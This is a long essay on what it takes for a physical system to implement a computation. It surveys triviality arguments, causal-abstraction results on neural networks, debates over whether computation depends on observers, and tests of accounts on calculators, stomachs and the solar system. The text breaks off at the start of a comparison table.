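In the actual run, the dial stays at 1 and the rock goes through ABABA. If someone had set the dial to 2 at the start, the rock would have gone through CDECD. The physical states that count as C occur at ticks 1 and 4 with the dial at 2, and each reliably leads to a state that counts as D. The same is true of every other line in the table. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more dial settings, but the method is the same. Chalmers concludes that every object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

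The strengthened condition fails here because a clock with a dial beside it meets the condition without running any program in particular. The steps are reliable, the clock causes them, and they would have happened in other circumstances. A dispositional condition would not help either, because a clock has a tendency to advance.

### States with separate parts

Chalmers attributes the problem to the use of finite-state automata, whose states have no internal structure, so a mapping can assign the label C to any physical condition. In *On implementing a computation* (1994), he defines implementation for combinatorial-state automata, whose states have several components, and holds that the account extends to every other kind of discrete computation. Each component has its own value and a rule that determines its next value from the present values of all the components. To implement such an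 automaton, a system must have a separate physical part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the rules require.

A small example shows how this blocks the trick. Let an automaton have two components, X and Y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step X takes the value that Y had, and Y takes the opposite of the value that X had. Starting from 0 and 0, it goes through these states:

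| Component | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we treated each pair of values as one unstructured state, a single clock could run through all four. Suppose instead that X must be in the left half of a rock and Y in the right half. We could put a clock in each half and label its ticks with the values in the table, and the actual run would match. But if the right half had been at 1 at step 1, with the left half still at 0, the rule would require the left half to be at 1 at step 2. The left clock runs independently of the right half, so it would still go to 0, and the rock therefore does not implement the automaton.

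The number of requirements grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components with two values each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of values. For each combination, all ten components must go to the right next value, which makes 10,240 separate requirements. An ordinary rock has no parts that depend on one another in this way. Programs of any practical interest have far more than ten components, so a rock or wall is very unlikely to satisfy their requirements by accident.

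### What the critics think remains

The requirement of separate parts still lets any miscellaneous collection of physical conditions count as a 1, as long as they all occur in the right part. Godfrey-Smith would therefore add that physical states which map to the same computational state must resemble one another. This rules out Putnam's groupings, since the rock's states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes have nothing in common except that Putnam assigned them all to A. But it is hard to say what counts as resemblance. Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude such groupings, so he preferred to rely on causes. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* also proposes a limit on which physical states can count as the same computational state. Anderson and Piccinini block the groupings with a condition on the information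 the states carry.

The philosopher Mark Sprevak is more pessimistic. He argues that Chalmers's account is not general enough and does not block the triviality arguments, and that the theories that do block them all have drawbacks. The separate-parts requirement shows the kind of drawback he means. An ordinary computer may move a number from one place in memory to another while a program runs, so a variable in the program need not have any fixed part of the machine to itself. Anyone judging a theory that adds a requirement to block the triviality arguments should therefore check what else that requirement excludes.

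Other critics argue for weaker conclusions that survive the repairs. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories which avoid Putnam's conclusion still allow one physical system to implement several complex automata at once. This raises the problem of which computation the system performs, but it does not mean that everything computes everything. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Chalmers could grant this, since he had already distinguished the trace from the automaton. Bishop's result matters more to someone who thinks that only what a system actually does can affect whether it has a mind than to an engineer, who needs a calculator to be right about sums that nobody has yet entered.

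Semantic accounts also require that a computing system represent something, and mechanistic accounts require that it have the function of computing. If few things meet these requirements, few things can compute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this works only if representation and function do not themselves depend on unrestricted interpretation. If we may interpret any state of a rock as representing any number, the semantic account fails the test in the same way as the simple mapping account.

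A theorist can also avoid the test by offering no sufficient condition for computing, which leaves Putnam with no condition to satisfy. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a basic concept, because philosophers have not managed to define cause, person or knowledge without circularity either. This is reasonable up to a point, since we can use the concept of a cause without defining it. But it gives us less to go on when judging disputed cases such as brains.

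### Implementation as causal abstraction

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same problem. A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them. Researchers can record and change every value inside a network while it runs, but they may still not know what method it uses. Many of them use the theory of causal abstraction to work this out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) turn that theory into an account of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

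They begin by describing both the physical system and the computation as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of certain others. To intervene on a model is to replace some of its rules, for example by holding a variable at 1 whatever the other variables do. The central condition is:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level system, such as a network, and H is the high-level computation. L_i is the system after an intervention i, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the computation. Run gives the final values of all the variables, and τ translates low-level values into high-level ones. The condition resembles Dehghani's one-line requirement, but it also covers runs in which someone intervenes on the system. It therefore includes a counterfactual requirement like Chalmers's.

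Geiger and colleagues allow τ to redescribe the system in terms of new variables, provided that no information is lost, and then to group low-level variables together and ignore differences within a group. A system implements a computation if some permitted redescription followed by some grouping satisfies the condition. The definition does not specify which redescriptions are permitted.

Their example of a redescription uses a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. One circuit works out whether each pair matches, first one and then the other, and compares the results. A second circuit also works out whether the first pair matches, but computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No single part of the second circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out from the circuit's two results,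 which agree exactly when the second pair matches. With the variables redescribed in this way, the second circuit implements the method of the first.

This may seem too generous. In the first circuit, we can make the machine treat the first pair as matching by setting one variable to 1. In the second, we also have to rewire another variable so that it responds only to the second pair.

But some redescription seems necessary. Geiger and others had earlier examined a network trained on this task, and they could not find the method of comparing pairs when they assigned the method's variables to separate sets of units. They did find it after rotating the space of the units' values, so that each new variable was a weighted sum of those values. Trained networks generally spread information over many overlapping units. Chalmers's requirement of a separate physical part for each component would thus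 exclude a network that researchers have good reason to say uses the method. Relaxing the requirement would remove the protection it gave.

### A theorem about neural networks

How much protection we lose became clear when Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on redescriptions, any network that meets five conditions implements any algorithm for the task it performs. In plain terms the conditions are:

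1. It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with sentences or digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different values in each layer, so no layer loses information.
3. For each layer and each possible output, some set of values in the layer would lead to that output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with room to spare.
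5. The network performs the task correctly on every input.

The proof builds a redescription that itself carries out the algorithm. Each new variable takes a different value for every state the layer can reach in normal running, so any one of them identifies the input. We can then look up the values of the algorithm's variables for that input, as if in a table. Interventions can combine the new variables' values in ways that never occur in normal running. The redescription assigns each such combination to a state of the layer from which the rest of the network happens to produce the output the algorithm requires. The third condition ensures that such states exist.

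Putnam's groupings contained the automaton's sequence of states in much the same way, and Geiger and colleagues recognise this when they call the theorem a stronger triviality argument. It is stronger because it holds under causal and counterfactual conditions that Putnam's construction did not meet. But it is more limited than his main result in another respect, because the algorithm must give the same outputs as the network. A network that adds does not implement an algorithm for multiplying. The theorem is closer to Putnam's weaker conclusion about automata with inputs and outputs.

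### Experiments with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn redescriptions from data, because a proof that a redescription exists does not show that anyone could find it. They scored each redescription by interchange-intervention accuracy, which measures how often a network and an algorithm respond the same way when someone swaps a value between two runs.

In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and then has Kristi give something to someone, and the network should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other person's name. The experimenters run the network on another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. They then insert the value that corresponds to the inner variable from that run into the run on the Juana and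 Kristi sentence. With its variable changed to match, the algorithm would output "Kristi". The swap succeeds if the network does too, and the accuracy is the percentage of successes on sentences held back for testing.

Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million adjustable weights. Only the two larger models learned the task when trained. But with a powerful enough redescription, untrained models of every size, with random weights, scored 100%. On the task with two pairs, a small untrained network scored over 80% for the algorithm that compares both pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing.

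The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because it requires a network to perform the task correctly, and a network with random weights does not. Sutter and colleagues did prove that language models of the usual design almost certainly meet the second condition before training, if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. But this shows only that an untrained model keeps the information it would need to perform the task, not that it uses that information.

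The high scores are possible because the measure is calculated from runs in which the experimenters have swapped something. In those runs, the learned redescription helps determine what goes back into the network, and a powerful one can supply an answer the network would not have reached by itself. The untrained model still gets the task wrong without a swap, so it does not implement the algorithm under a definition that also requires agreement on ordinary runs. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the measure than for the claim that random networks implement algorithms.

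Two further results limit what the experiments show. A third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% even on a trained network. The redescription could fit 1,000 examples almost perfectly but not 1,280,000, so Sutter and colleagues concluded that it lacked the capacity to achieve what is possible under the theorem. Geiger and colleagues report that such redescriptions were strikingly hard to find. The search usually succeeded for the other algorithms, but it failed on one of five further copies of the largest language model with different random starting weights.

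The other result came from testing with names that had not been used to learn the redescription. The untrained model of 410 million weights no longer matched, while the trained model still matched perfectly. The redescription for the untrained model had apparently depended on the particular names used to learn it.

### Accepting the result

One response is to permit only simple redescriptions, such as rotations. The theorem's construction then no longer works, and in the language experiments rotations came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. But making this restriction part of the definition of implementation would be arbitrary. Some small networks store information in more complicated ways, which a rule permitting only rotations would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a redescription may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

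Geiger and colleagues accept the result instead. They are inclined to count a network as implementing an algorithm under any redescription, because an experimenter can use each one to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They add that a true claim of implementation may still explain very little, and look for good explanations among those that carry over to new cases.

This position fails the test less badly than the simple mapping account does, because a network that gives the wrong answers still does not implement the algorithm. But it does not distinguish between methods of performing a task, provided that the network is large enough for them. If a psychologist claims that children solve the problem of the two pairs by comparing each pair separately, and a rival claims that they use another method, both could be right about implementation. The dispute would have to be about which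 description explains more. Anyone who wants implementation to settle it must specify which redescriptions are allowed, and justify that choice without relying on which algorithm they hope to find.

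## Testing whether computing is a fact or an observer's choice

Any rule about which mappings or redescriptions to allow has to come from somewhere. If people choose the rule to suit their purposes, then what a device computes may depend on them as well as on the device. Piccinini's objectivity demand excludes this by making computing a matter of fact, but as Shagrir points out, "a matter of fact" can mean two things:

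- Observer-independence means that a thing's computing does not depend on anyone who observes, uses or designs it.
- Constraint means that strict limits apply to which computational descriptions fit a thing, so nobody is free to interpret it as they like.

Like a toaster, a banknote depends on people, but there are still limits on what counts as one. It is money only because people accept it as money, but a shopkeeper who finds a forged note in the till cannot make it genuine by deciding that it is.

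| | Independent of observers? | Limits on how we may describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| An electron | Yes | Yes |
| A banknote | No | Yes |
| A face that someone sees in a cloud | No | Hardly any |
| A rock running a program, on the simple mapping account | Yes | Hardly any |

In the last row, whether a mapping from a rock to a program exists is a mathematical question, so the answer doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But such mappings exist for nearly every program, so the account sets almost no limit on what the rock computes. An account that passed the previous test already imposes some constraint, so the rest of this test mainly concerns observer-independence.

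### Searle on symbols and physics

Searle used his wall to argue that nearly anything could run a program. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), also gave an argument that does not mention walls. Searle's own summary has four steps:

1. Textbooks define computation as the manipulation of symbols according to their syntax, or form.
2. Every symbol is a physical thing, but physics does not define "symbol" or "same symbol".
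3. So people do not discover computation in the physics of a thing. They assign it.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain is intrinsically a digital computer, although anyone could interpret it as one.

A chalk mark, a voltage and a bead on an abacus can all be a 1, but no physical property they share makes them a 1.

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, distinguishes Searle's argument about observer relativity from his better-known claim about meaning. In Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese produces sensible replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters. Searle concluded that the rules do not give the characters meaning. He later went further and questioned whether a machine contains any symbols at all until someone treats its states as symbols.

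Philosophers disagree about how much Searle's argument that computation depends on an observer relies on his argument that a wall can run a program. *Searle's Argument*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, reconstructs the observer argument from the premise that if many kinds of thing can run a program, anything can. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts, which stops a wall from running most programs, would then defeat it. But Preston treats the two arguments as separate, and quotes Searle as saying that further restrictions on the definition of computation do not help. For Searle, the "really deep problem" is that syntax depends on an observer.

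On Preston's reading, the third step is the weak point. Physics does not define "kidney" or "river delta" either, but it doesn't follow that people assign kidneys to bodies. Searle needs a further reason to think that only an observer can make two physical states count as the same symbol. On the mechanistic account, two voltages instead count as the same digit if the machine responds to them in the same way.

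### Schweizer's conventionalism

Paul Schweizer argues that kidneys and computers should be treated differently because a kidney has to filter waste from blood, which is a matter of chemical cause and effect, while a computer's inputs are symbols, and only an outside agent can interpret a physical state as a symbol. In *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, Schweizer (2019) concludes that physical computation is a conventional kind, founded on human choices, rather than a natural kind.

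Schweizer proposes a "computational stance", modelled on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a person or machine will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, without claiming that the beliefs are objectively real. Schweizer keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that almost any physical system then has mappings to almost any computation. He says that the same oxygen molecules belong to countless mathematical sets and that this troubles nobody. We pick out the sets that interest us, as we do in a census, and in his view we pick out computations by how useful they are.

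Schweizer's best argument is that physics alone does not determine whether a device has made an error. Suppose a device gives the right answer to 50,000 additions, but a mechanical fault makes it give wrong answers for some larger numbers. We could say that it is adding and making mistakes, or that it is correctly computing a different function, which agrees with addition on the sums we tried. The device obeys the laws of physics under both descriptions. Schweizer compares this with a chess player who avoids checkmate by throwing the opponent's queen out of the window, which breaks the rules of chess but no law of nature. He concludes that people set the standard of correctness, and that there is no objective fact about which function the device computes.

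Defenders of the mechanistic account reply that the device's function sets the standard, since a calculator is for adding. Schweizer answers that an artefact's function comes from its designers, so the standard still depends on people. He also doubts that evolution gives organs purposes. A useful trait spreads because its bearers leave more offspring, and he thinks theorists project a purpose onto this process when they say what the trait is "for".

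Coelho Mollo answers each point. He says that what a designer intended is itself a fact, so a function that depends on it is no less objective. Biologists also explain a great deal by what organs are supposed to do, and philosophers have several theories that ground this in the organs' causal effects or their history of selection. His answer about designers secures constraint but gives up observer-independence for artefacts, because a calculator's function then depends on people's minds, rather as a banknote's value does. His answer about organs would secure both for brains if one of those theories succeeds. He acknowledges that the controversy over natural functions is far from settled.

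### Two arguments against causal and counterfactual conditions

Schweizer also argues that computing does not require the causal and counterfactual conditions that philosophers added to the simple mapping account. Turing's original model of computing was a person working with pencil and paper. Schweizer writes out how a small Turing machine adds one to a number by turning a row of two 1s into a row of three. He argues that the successive drawings on the page are a correct computation, even though the person's understanding of the instructions, not the previous drawing, causes each new one.

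This example is less damaging than it looks. A person working through the steps has to read the latest drawing before making the next, and would draw something different if someone had altered it, so the person and the paper together have the kind of causal order that Chalmers requires. Schweizer adds that a word processor displaying the same drawings from a stored file also implements the computation. In that case the drawings don't affect one another, but it seems more natural to call them a record of a computation than an implementation of one.

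Schweizer's other argument is that no physical device can do everything its abstract counterpart can. A calculator that accepts six digits can't add a million to a million. The counterfactual condition requires a device to be able to handle inputs that nobody actually gives it. Schweizer asks how many, and he thinks any answer will reflect our purposes. A defender of the condition can reply that the calculator fully implements addition for numbers up to 999,999. Our purposes explain why we care about that function, but they don't affect whether the calculator gets those sums right.

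### Thin and thick perspectives

Joe Dewhurst holds a less permissive antirealist view, called computational perspectivalism. According to Coelho Mollo, Dewhurst wants to keep the mechanistic account but drop its claim that devices and organs objectively have purposes. On this view, a mechanism has the function of computing only from a perspective in which ascribing that function helps to explain something. Dewhurst draws on the philosopher Carl Craver, who argues that our interests determine how we divide the world into mechanisms. Someone who wants to know how a laptop runs programs will divide it into memory and transistors, while someone who wants to know how it gets rid of heat will look at the power supply and the fans, and both will pick out real causes.

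Dewhurst's view implies that almost everything computes something from some perspective, but not that everything computes everything, because a description that posits digits the device doesn't respond to systematically is wrong from any perspective.

Coelho Mollo replies by distinguishing thin perspectives from thick ones. A thin perspective consists of little more than one person's interests. For example, someone might regard a lamp as computing the identity function, whose output always equals its input, just to illustrate a distinction. A thick perspective contains the theories, methods, standards and aims of a scientific community. Neuroscientists cannot declare that a brain region computes whatever they like, because their colleagues will test the proposal against experiments and rival hypotheses. Thick perspectives therefore considerably limit what counts as computing, and Coelho Mollo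 thinks they can exclude the lamp and the stomach.

He then asks what a thick perspective reveals. If it reveals features the system has regardless of perspective, perspectivalism is no longer a separate view. It becomes a causal account if those features are only patterns of cause and effect, and the mechanistic account if they include what the system is for. To keep their view distinct, perspectivalists must hold either that computation is a useful fiction, which is how he reads Schweizer, or that our perspectives bring it into existence, as social practices do with money.

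He argues against the fiction view on the grounds that scientists normally accept as real, at least provisionally, whatever their best explanations mention. Anyone who makes an exception for computation needs a reason, and he thinks the only one available is scepticism about natural functions. He also argues against the comparison with money. Computation, he says, seems to be the wrong kind of thing to depend on social practice, since scientists mostly assume that computing systems would exist even if nobody took a perspective on them. This argument is persuasive for brains but less so for laptops, because a laptop's states stand for chess pieces or salaries only by convention.

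Coelho Mollo also objects that both views make the computational theory of the mind circular. If computing exists only in an observer's interpretation, it cannot be what makes observers able to think. Antirealists would then have refuted a scientific hypothesis without doing any experiments. Dewhurst and Schweizer accept this consequence, so the objection shows what someone must give up to hold their views, but not that the views are false.

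### How much objectivity science needs

Piccinini's appeal to the evidence that engineers and neuroscientists produce is a good argument that evidence constrains which systems we can say compute, but it does not establish that computing is independent of observers. A bank clerk also uses evidence, such as a watermark, to settle whether a banknote is genuine, even though what counts as a genuine banknote depends on human convention.

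Shagrir makes the demand for objectivity more precise by asking about each computational property of a system separately. He distinguishes three grades, using "objective" in the sense of observer-independent:

| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Strong objectivity | Every computational property of every computing system is objective |
| Partial objectivity 1 | Every computational property of some computing systems is objective |
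| Partial objectivity 2 | Some computational properties of every computing system are objective |

The two partial grades are compatible, and neither implies the other. To apply them, Shagrir supposes that a system computes if it implements a finite-state automaton and operates on representations. A laptop implements certain automata whatever anyone thinks of it, but whether its states represent chess pieces or salaries depends on how people interpret them. On this account, the laptop has some objective computational properties and some conventional ones, so strong objectivity is false.

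A brain also implements automata. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that some things represent naturally, without anyone to interpret them. If brains do, both kinds of property are objective in a brain, so brains would satisfy the first partial grade. Laptops and brains would both be consistent with the second. The argument does not depend on representation in particular. Shagrir notes that we could replace his two conditions with others, such as medium independence and function.

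Scientific practice does not need strong objectivity. Engineers who examine an unfamiliar chip need it to have some objective properties for them to find, and the second partial grade ensures that it does. That grade does not ensure that the particular property a neuroscientist is looking for is objective, but the first partial grade does, if it covers brains. Together the two grades give both sciences slightly more than they need, because a neuroscientist needs only the properties under study to be objective.

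Shagrir holds that his own account meets this combined demand, but he would not require even this much in advance. He cites Rosa Cao, who argues that neuroscientists' working notions of computation and representation are more observer-relative than theoretical psychologists often assume. If she is right, computational descriptions of brains might be useful without satisfying the first partial grade.

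### The mapmaker dispute of 2026

The dispute about observers reopened in March 2026 with *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026), a paper on whether AI systems could be conscious. Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind, argues that computation is a description rather than a physical process, and that it requires a "mapmaker", an experiencing agent who turns continuous physics into a finite set of symbols.

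He separates two things that happen when a circuit stores a 1. A transistor may settle at a stable level of about 5 volts, which he calls discretization and regards as ordinary physics. Treating that level as one symbol from a fixed list is alphabetization, which he says only a mapmaker can do. For instance, a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical event, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker treats both voltages as the same symbol.

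Lerchner uses a melody to argue that the mechanistic account needs a mapmaker. A device steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on how the voltages are mapped to meanings, the series is a tune, the same tune played backwards, or a stream of share prices. Nothing in the voltages favours one mapping, so he concludes that the mechanism does not determine the computation. He also infers that computation requires conscious agents to exist first, and so cannot produce consciousness. Coelho Mollo described the same circularity but counts it against antirealism, while Lerchner uses it to reject the computational theory of mind.

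Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, reply that Lerchner has run together three choices:

- Choosing labels means deciding what to call the states, such as "1" or "middle C". Ma and Kanai grant that this depends entirely on the observer.
- Choosing how to divide the system means deciding where it begins and ends, which variables describe it, and which interventions on it to consider. Scientists make this choice, but experiments can show that it was a bad one.
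- Choosing the grain means deciding how finely to distinguish the system's states. Ma and Kanai argue that once scientists have divided the system, its own dynamics can determine the grain.

The melody example shows only that we can choose labels freely. Renaming the voltages changes no prediction about what the device will do, so a label cannot be mistaken. But a division or a grain can be mistaken, because it leads to predictions about what will happen when someone intervenes, and those predictions may fail.

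Effective information, a measure from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, is one way to fix the grain. To calculate it, we set the system to each of its states equally often and measure, in bits, how much knowing the state we set reduces our uncertainty about the next one. Suppose a device can be at 1, 2, 3 or 4 volts. From 1, 2 or 3 volts it moves at random to one of those three levels, and from 4 volts it stays there. If we group levels, setting a group means picking one of its levels at random.

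| How we group the levels | Effective information |
|---|---|
| Four separate levels | 0.81 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 together; 4 alone | 1 bit |
| 1 and 2 together; 3 and 4 together | 0.08 bits |

The second grouping scores highest because the device always stays in the group where we put it. Under the third grouping, it leaves that group a third of the time. Swapping the labels "0" and "1" doesn't change any of the figures.

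Ma and Kanai admit that this independence is conditional. Someone had to choose voltage as the variable and effective information as the measure. Other measures can give a different grain for the same system, and Ma and Kanai do not claim that the system itself determines how to divide it. It is also unclear whether a device always computes at the grain with the highest score. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 can turn a description of an AND gate into a description of an OR gate, so their view seems to let the observer decide which gate it is.

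Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, side with Lerchner, though they trace most of his argument to Searle and other earlier writers. They accept that mechanistic accounts constrain computational descriptions. But someone must decide what counts as a state, where the system ends and how to map it, and they argue that physical facts alone do not settle these choices.

Ma and Kanai already grant much of this, so the disagreement is about whether something depends on observers if describing it involves a choice that evidence can overturn. If it does, then so do kidneys and weather fronts, because scientists also have to decide where those begin and end, and computing has no special problem. Lerchner's argument is convincing about labels, but it does not show that grouping voltages is equally arbitrary. A circuit may respond to 2.0 and 2.1 volts in the same way whether or not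 anyone has labelled them.

### What to ask of an account

Anyone judging an account should examine its conditions one at a time, because some may depend on people and others may not.

1. Does the condition mention designers, users or interpreters? It may do so indirectly, through a word such as "function" or "represents".
2. If it does, could those people be mistaken about what the device computes? Users can be mistaken if a designer's intention settles the matter. If each onlooker's reading settles it, nobody can be mistaken, and the account allows free interpretation after all.
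3. Could a brain meet the condition without an interpreter? An account needs this if it is to support the view that minds consist in computing.
4. Does the answer rely on a theory that someone still has to supply, such as a theory of natural functions?

| Account | What depends on people in a laptop | What depends on people in a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Nothing, but the account hardly limits what it computes | The same |
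| Causal | Nothing, once we have fixed how to group its states | The same |
| Mechanistic | What the laptop is for | Nothing, if organs have natural functions |
| Semantic | What its states represent | Nothing, if some representation is natural |
| Schweizer's conventionalism | Which computation we ascribe to it | The same |

An account can reasonably make a laptop's computing depend partly on designers or users, but it should fail if it leaves engineers nothing to discover, or if it is meant to explain minds by computation but needs a mind to interpret the brain. When an account gives people a role, we should specify what they are doing with an object before asking whether it computes. Shagrir, for example, denies that stomachs compute, but allows that one might if we assigned numbers to its states and it met the other conditions.

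## Testing the account on clear cases: calculators, stomachs and lawn sprinklers

Once we have specified what people are doing with an object, if anything, we can check whether an account gives the right verdict on it. The judge should already have a list of things that clearly compute and things that clearly do not. The test then goes as follows:

1. Check each object on the list against the account's conditions one at a time, and write down which conditions it fails.
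2. Record an error of strictness for each clear computer that the account leaves out, and an error of liberality for each clear non-computer that it lets in.
3. Note which condition kept each non-computer out. If one condition does nearly all of this work, the account depends on that condition being sound.
4. Try some everyday devices that nobody put on the list, such as locks and sprinklers. Rocks and hurricanes are easy to exclude, but locks and sprinklers have purposes and respond in a regular way to what we do to them.
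5. For each error, find out whether the account's defenders accept the verdict and what accepting it costs them.

### An account that is too strict

A laptop stores a program, a list of instructions that determines what it does next. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who both argued that thinking is computing, thought that any computing system needs something like this. As Piccinini describes their account, a system computes only if internal representations of rules cause its steps.

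Suppose we build Block's parity checker out of gears. Each 1 moves a wheel from one position to the other, and each 0 leaves it where it is. The machine's table exists on paper, but nothing inside the machine represents it, so on this account the machine does not compute. The account also excludes the many digital and analog computers whose builders hardwired the operations instead of storing a program. These are serious errors. Even a laptop relies on hardwired parts, since the circuits that carry out its program contain no further instructions for doing so.

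The philosopher Robert Cummins also tied computing to programs, but he held that a system executes a program whenever it follows the steps the program describes. By this standard, the gears compute. But as Piccinini points out, this makes it hard to say what a programmable computer has that the gears lack. He adds that some automatic looms execute programs without computing, because they perform the same operations whatever thread they receive. If he is right, executing a program is neither necessary nor sufficient for computing.

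### Accounts that are too liberal

Causal accounts make the opposite error and include too much, because every physical system has some causal pattern that matches a computation. Even a rock that remains a rock implements a one-state automaton. The view that every physical system performs at least one computation is called limited pancomputationalism. Unlike the unlimited version, it allows for facts about which computations a system performs.

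The solar system is the case that philosophers dispute most. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, start from a counterfactual account. A system computes a function f if there is a mapping M such that, for every input state i, putting the system into i would reliably lead it to the state

M⁻¹(f(M(i)))

M translates the physical state into an input for f, and M⁻¹ translates the output of f back into a physical state. Let i be the positions, velocities and masses of the sun and planets today, and let f be the function that gives their arrangement a year later under the laws of motion. The planets would follow the same laws if someone moved them to new positions, so the solar system meets the condition and computes f.

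Jack Copeland tried to avoid this result by also requiring an architecture and an algorithm. An architecture is the set of basic operations a machine provides, and an algorithm is a procedure built from them. One algorithm for predicting planetary motion needs a machine that can shift the binary digits in a register, or storage unit, one place to the right. Copeland thought it ludicrous to suppose the solar system contains registers, and he challenged anyone who disagreed to describe its architecture.

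Campbell and Yang answer with a much simpler machine, a loop of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. They imagine three rulers along each of two axes through the sun, marked with alternating positive and negative bars that get shorter from one ruler to the next. If the Earth lies in a positive bar on the first two rulers and a negative bar on the other four, its position is recorded as 110000. If it then moves to 011000, the machine needs rules that change the first string into the second. Such rules can always be written because each one sets a single cell and can depend on all the others. With enough rulers for every planet's position, velocity and mass, the loop of cells would track the whole solar system. Copeland also required that the mapping be available in advance and hold for other starting states. Astronomers can predict eclipses, and the laws of motion apply to any starting arrangement,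 so Campbell and Yang conclude that the solar system computes on Copeland's account too.

Their construction can give one state of the machine two different successors. Any finite set of rulers gives the same digits to slightly different positions, and planets starting from those positions may later end up on opposite sides of a boundary between bars. More rulers would make this rarer but would not prevent it. A digital circuit avoids the problem because, as Piccinini explains, engineers choose components that settle only at voltages that count as digits. But this flaw does not help the counterfactual account exclude the solar system, because f can be a function of continuous quantities instead of digits.

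### How much harm limited pancomputationalism does

If everything computes, digital computers compute in the same sense as rocks and hurricanes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems unfair to computer science, because building a machine that computes reliably takes a lot of difficult technical work. The view also seems to weaken the claim that thinking is computing, because that claim would no longer identify anything special about brains.

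Supporters reply that the explanation depends on which computation a system performs. Campbell and Yang hold that the solar system computes, as a brain does, but has no mind because it computes different things. In their view, a definition of the everyday word "compute" must exclude the solar system, but an account of what sort of computing could produce a mind need not. This is a good defence of the counterfactual account as part of a theory of mind, but supporters who make it concede that the account fails to explain what distinguishes calculators from rocks.

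Another objection is that too many computations fit each system. We can model a galaxy as a grid of cells, and each choice of cell size and time step gives a different computation. Supporters must either accept that the galaxy performs all of these computations at once or find a reason to single one out.

Anderson and Piccinini object to the idea that a system's causal structure amounts to a computation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that even in a computer circuit, we have to ignore much of what happens physically to map it to a computation. This is an objection to the view that a computation mirrors all of a system's causes and effects. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's view, which requires only that some causal pattern in the system match the computation.

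Philosophers who tolerate limited pancomputationalism do so for different reasons. Chalmers thinks the important question is whether a system does its characteristic work by computing. Matthias Scheutz holds that every system performs a few computations, some of which encode the others, and that the system's objective properties determine which computations it performs. Shagrir accepts only that every physical system could perform some computation under certain circumstances.

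Shagrir also argues that Chalmers's tolerance misses the real problem. An artificial neural network can solve the puzzle of placing n queens on an n-by-n board so that none attacks another. The network has one unit for each square. Units in the same row inhibit one another, and the network settles into a stable pattern that gives a solution. The physicists who developed networks of this type borrowed the mathematics of spin glasses, magnetic materials whose particles influence one another. A magnetic lattice could have the same causal organisation as the network and settle in the same way as it cools. Yet the physicists describe only the network as computing.

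Chalmers cannot treat the lattice as he treats the stomach, because the lattice is already described only by its causal organisation, and scientists still don't call it a computer. This is good evidence that implementing an automaton is not what scientists mean by computing. Campbell and Yang could reply that they are not trying to capture what scientists mean.

### The mechanistic account

Piccinini designed the mechanistic account to let in calculators and keep out stomachs without requiring either stored rules or representation. In the 2015 version, as Maley sets it out, a physical computing system is a mechanism with the teleological function of computing, and computing is the processing of vehicles by a medium-independent rule. Each term has a particular meaning:

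- A mechanism is a set of parts organised so that their activities together produce some result, as the chambers and valves of a heart together move blood.
- A teleological function is what something is for. The pigments that make some people's eyes green play a causal role but have no purpose, whereas a heart beats in order to pump blood. Piccinini defines such a function as a stable contribution to a goal of an organism, such as survival, and he applies this to artefacts as well as organs.
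- A vehicle is a physical variable, such as the voltage at a point in a circuit, or a value of that variable, such as 5 volts.
- A rule is any mapping from inputs, and possibly internal states, to outputs. The system need not contain a statement of the rule, so the account avoids Fodor and Pylyshyn's error.
- A rule is medium independent if it responds only to differences between vehicles along certain dimensions and ignores their other physical properties. Piccinini calls these dimensions degrees of freedom. A robot that can move only forwards, backwards, left and right has two degrees of freedom in its position, whether it is plastic or steel.

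Medium independence requires more than being able to build a thing in several ways. Corkscrews can use levers or screws and be made from various metals, but every corkscrew has to pull out a cork. The rule for adding binary digits, however, can be stated without referring to any material, so any material will do if it has enough degrees of freedom and we can control them.

### A calculator, a stomach and a rock

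| Condition | Calculator | Stomach | Rock |
|---|---|---|---|
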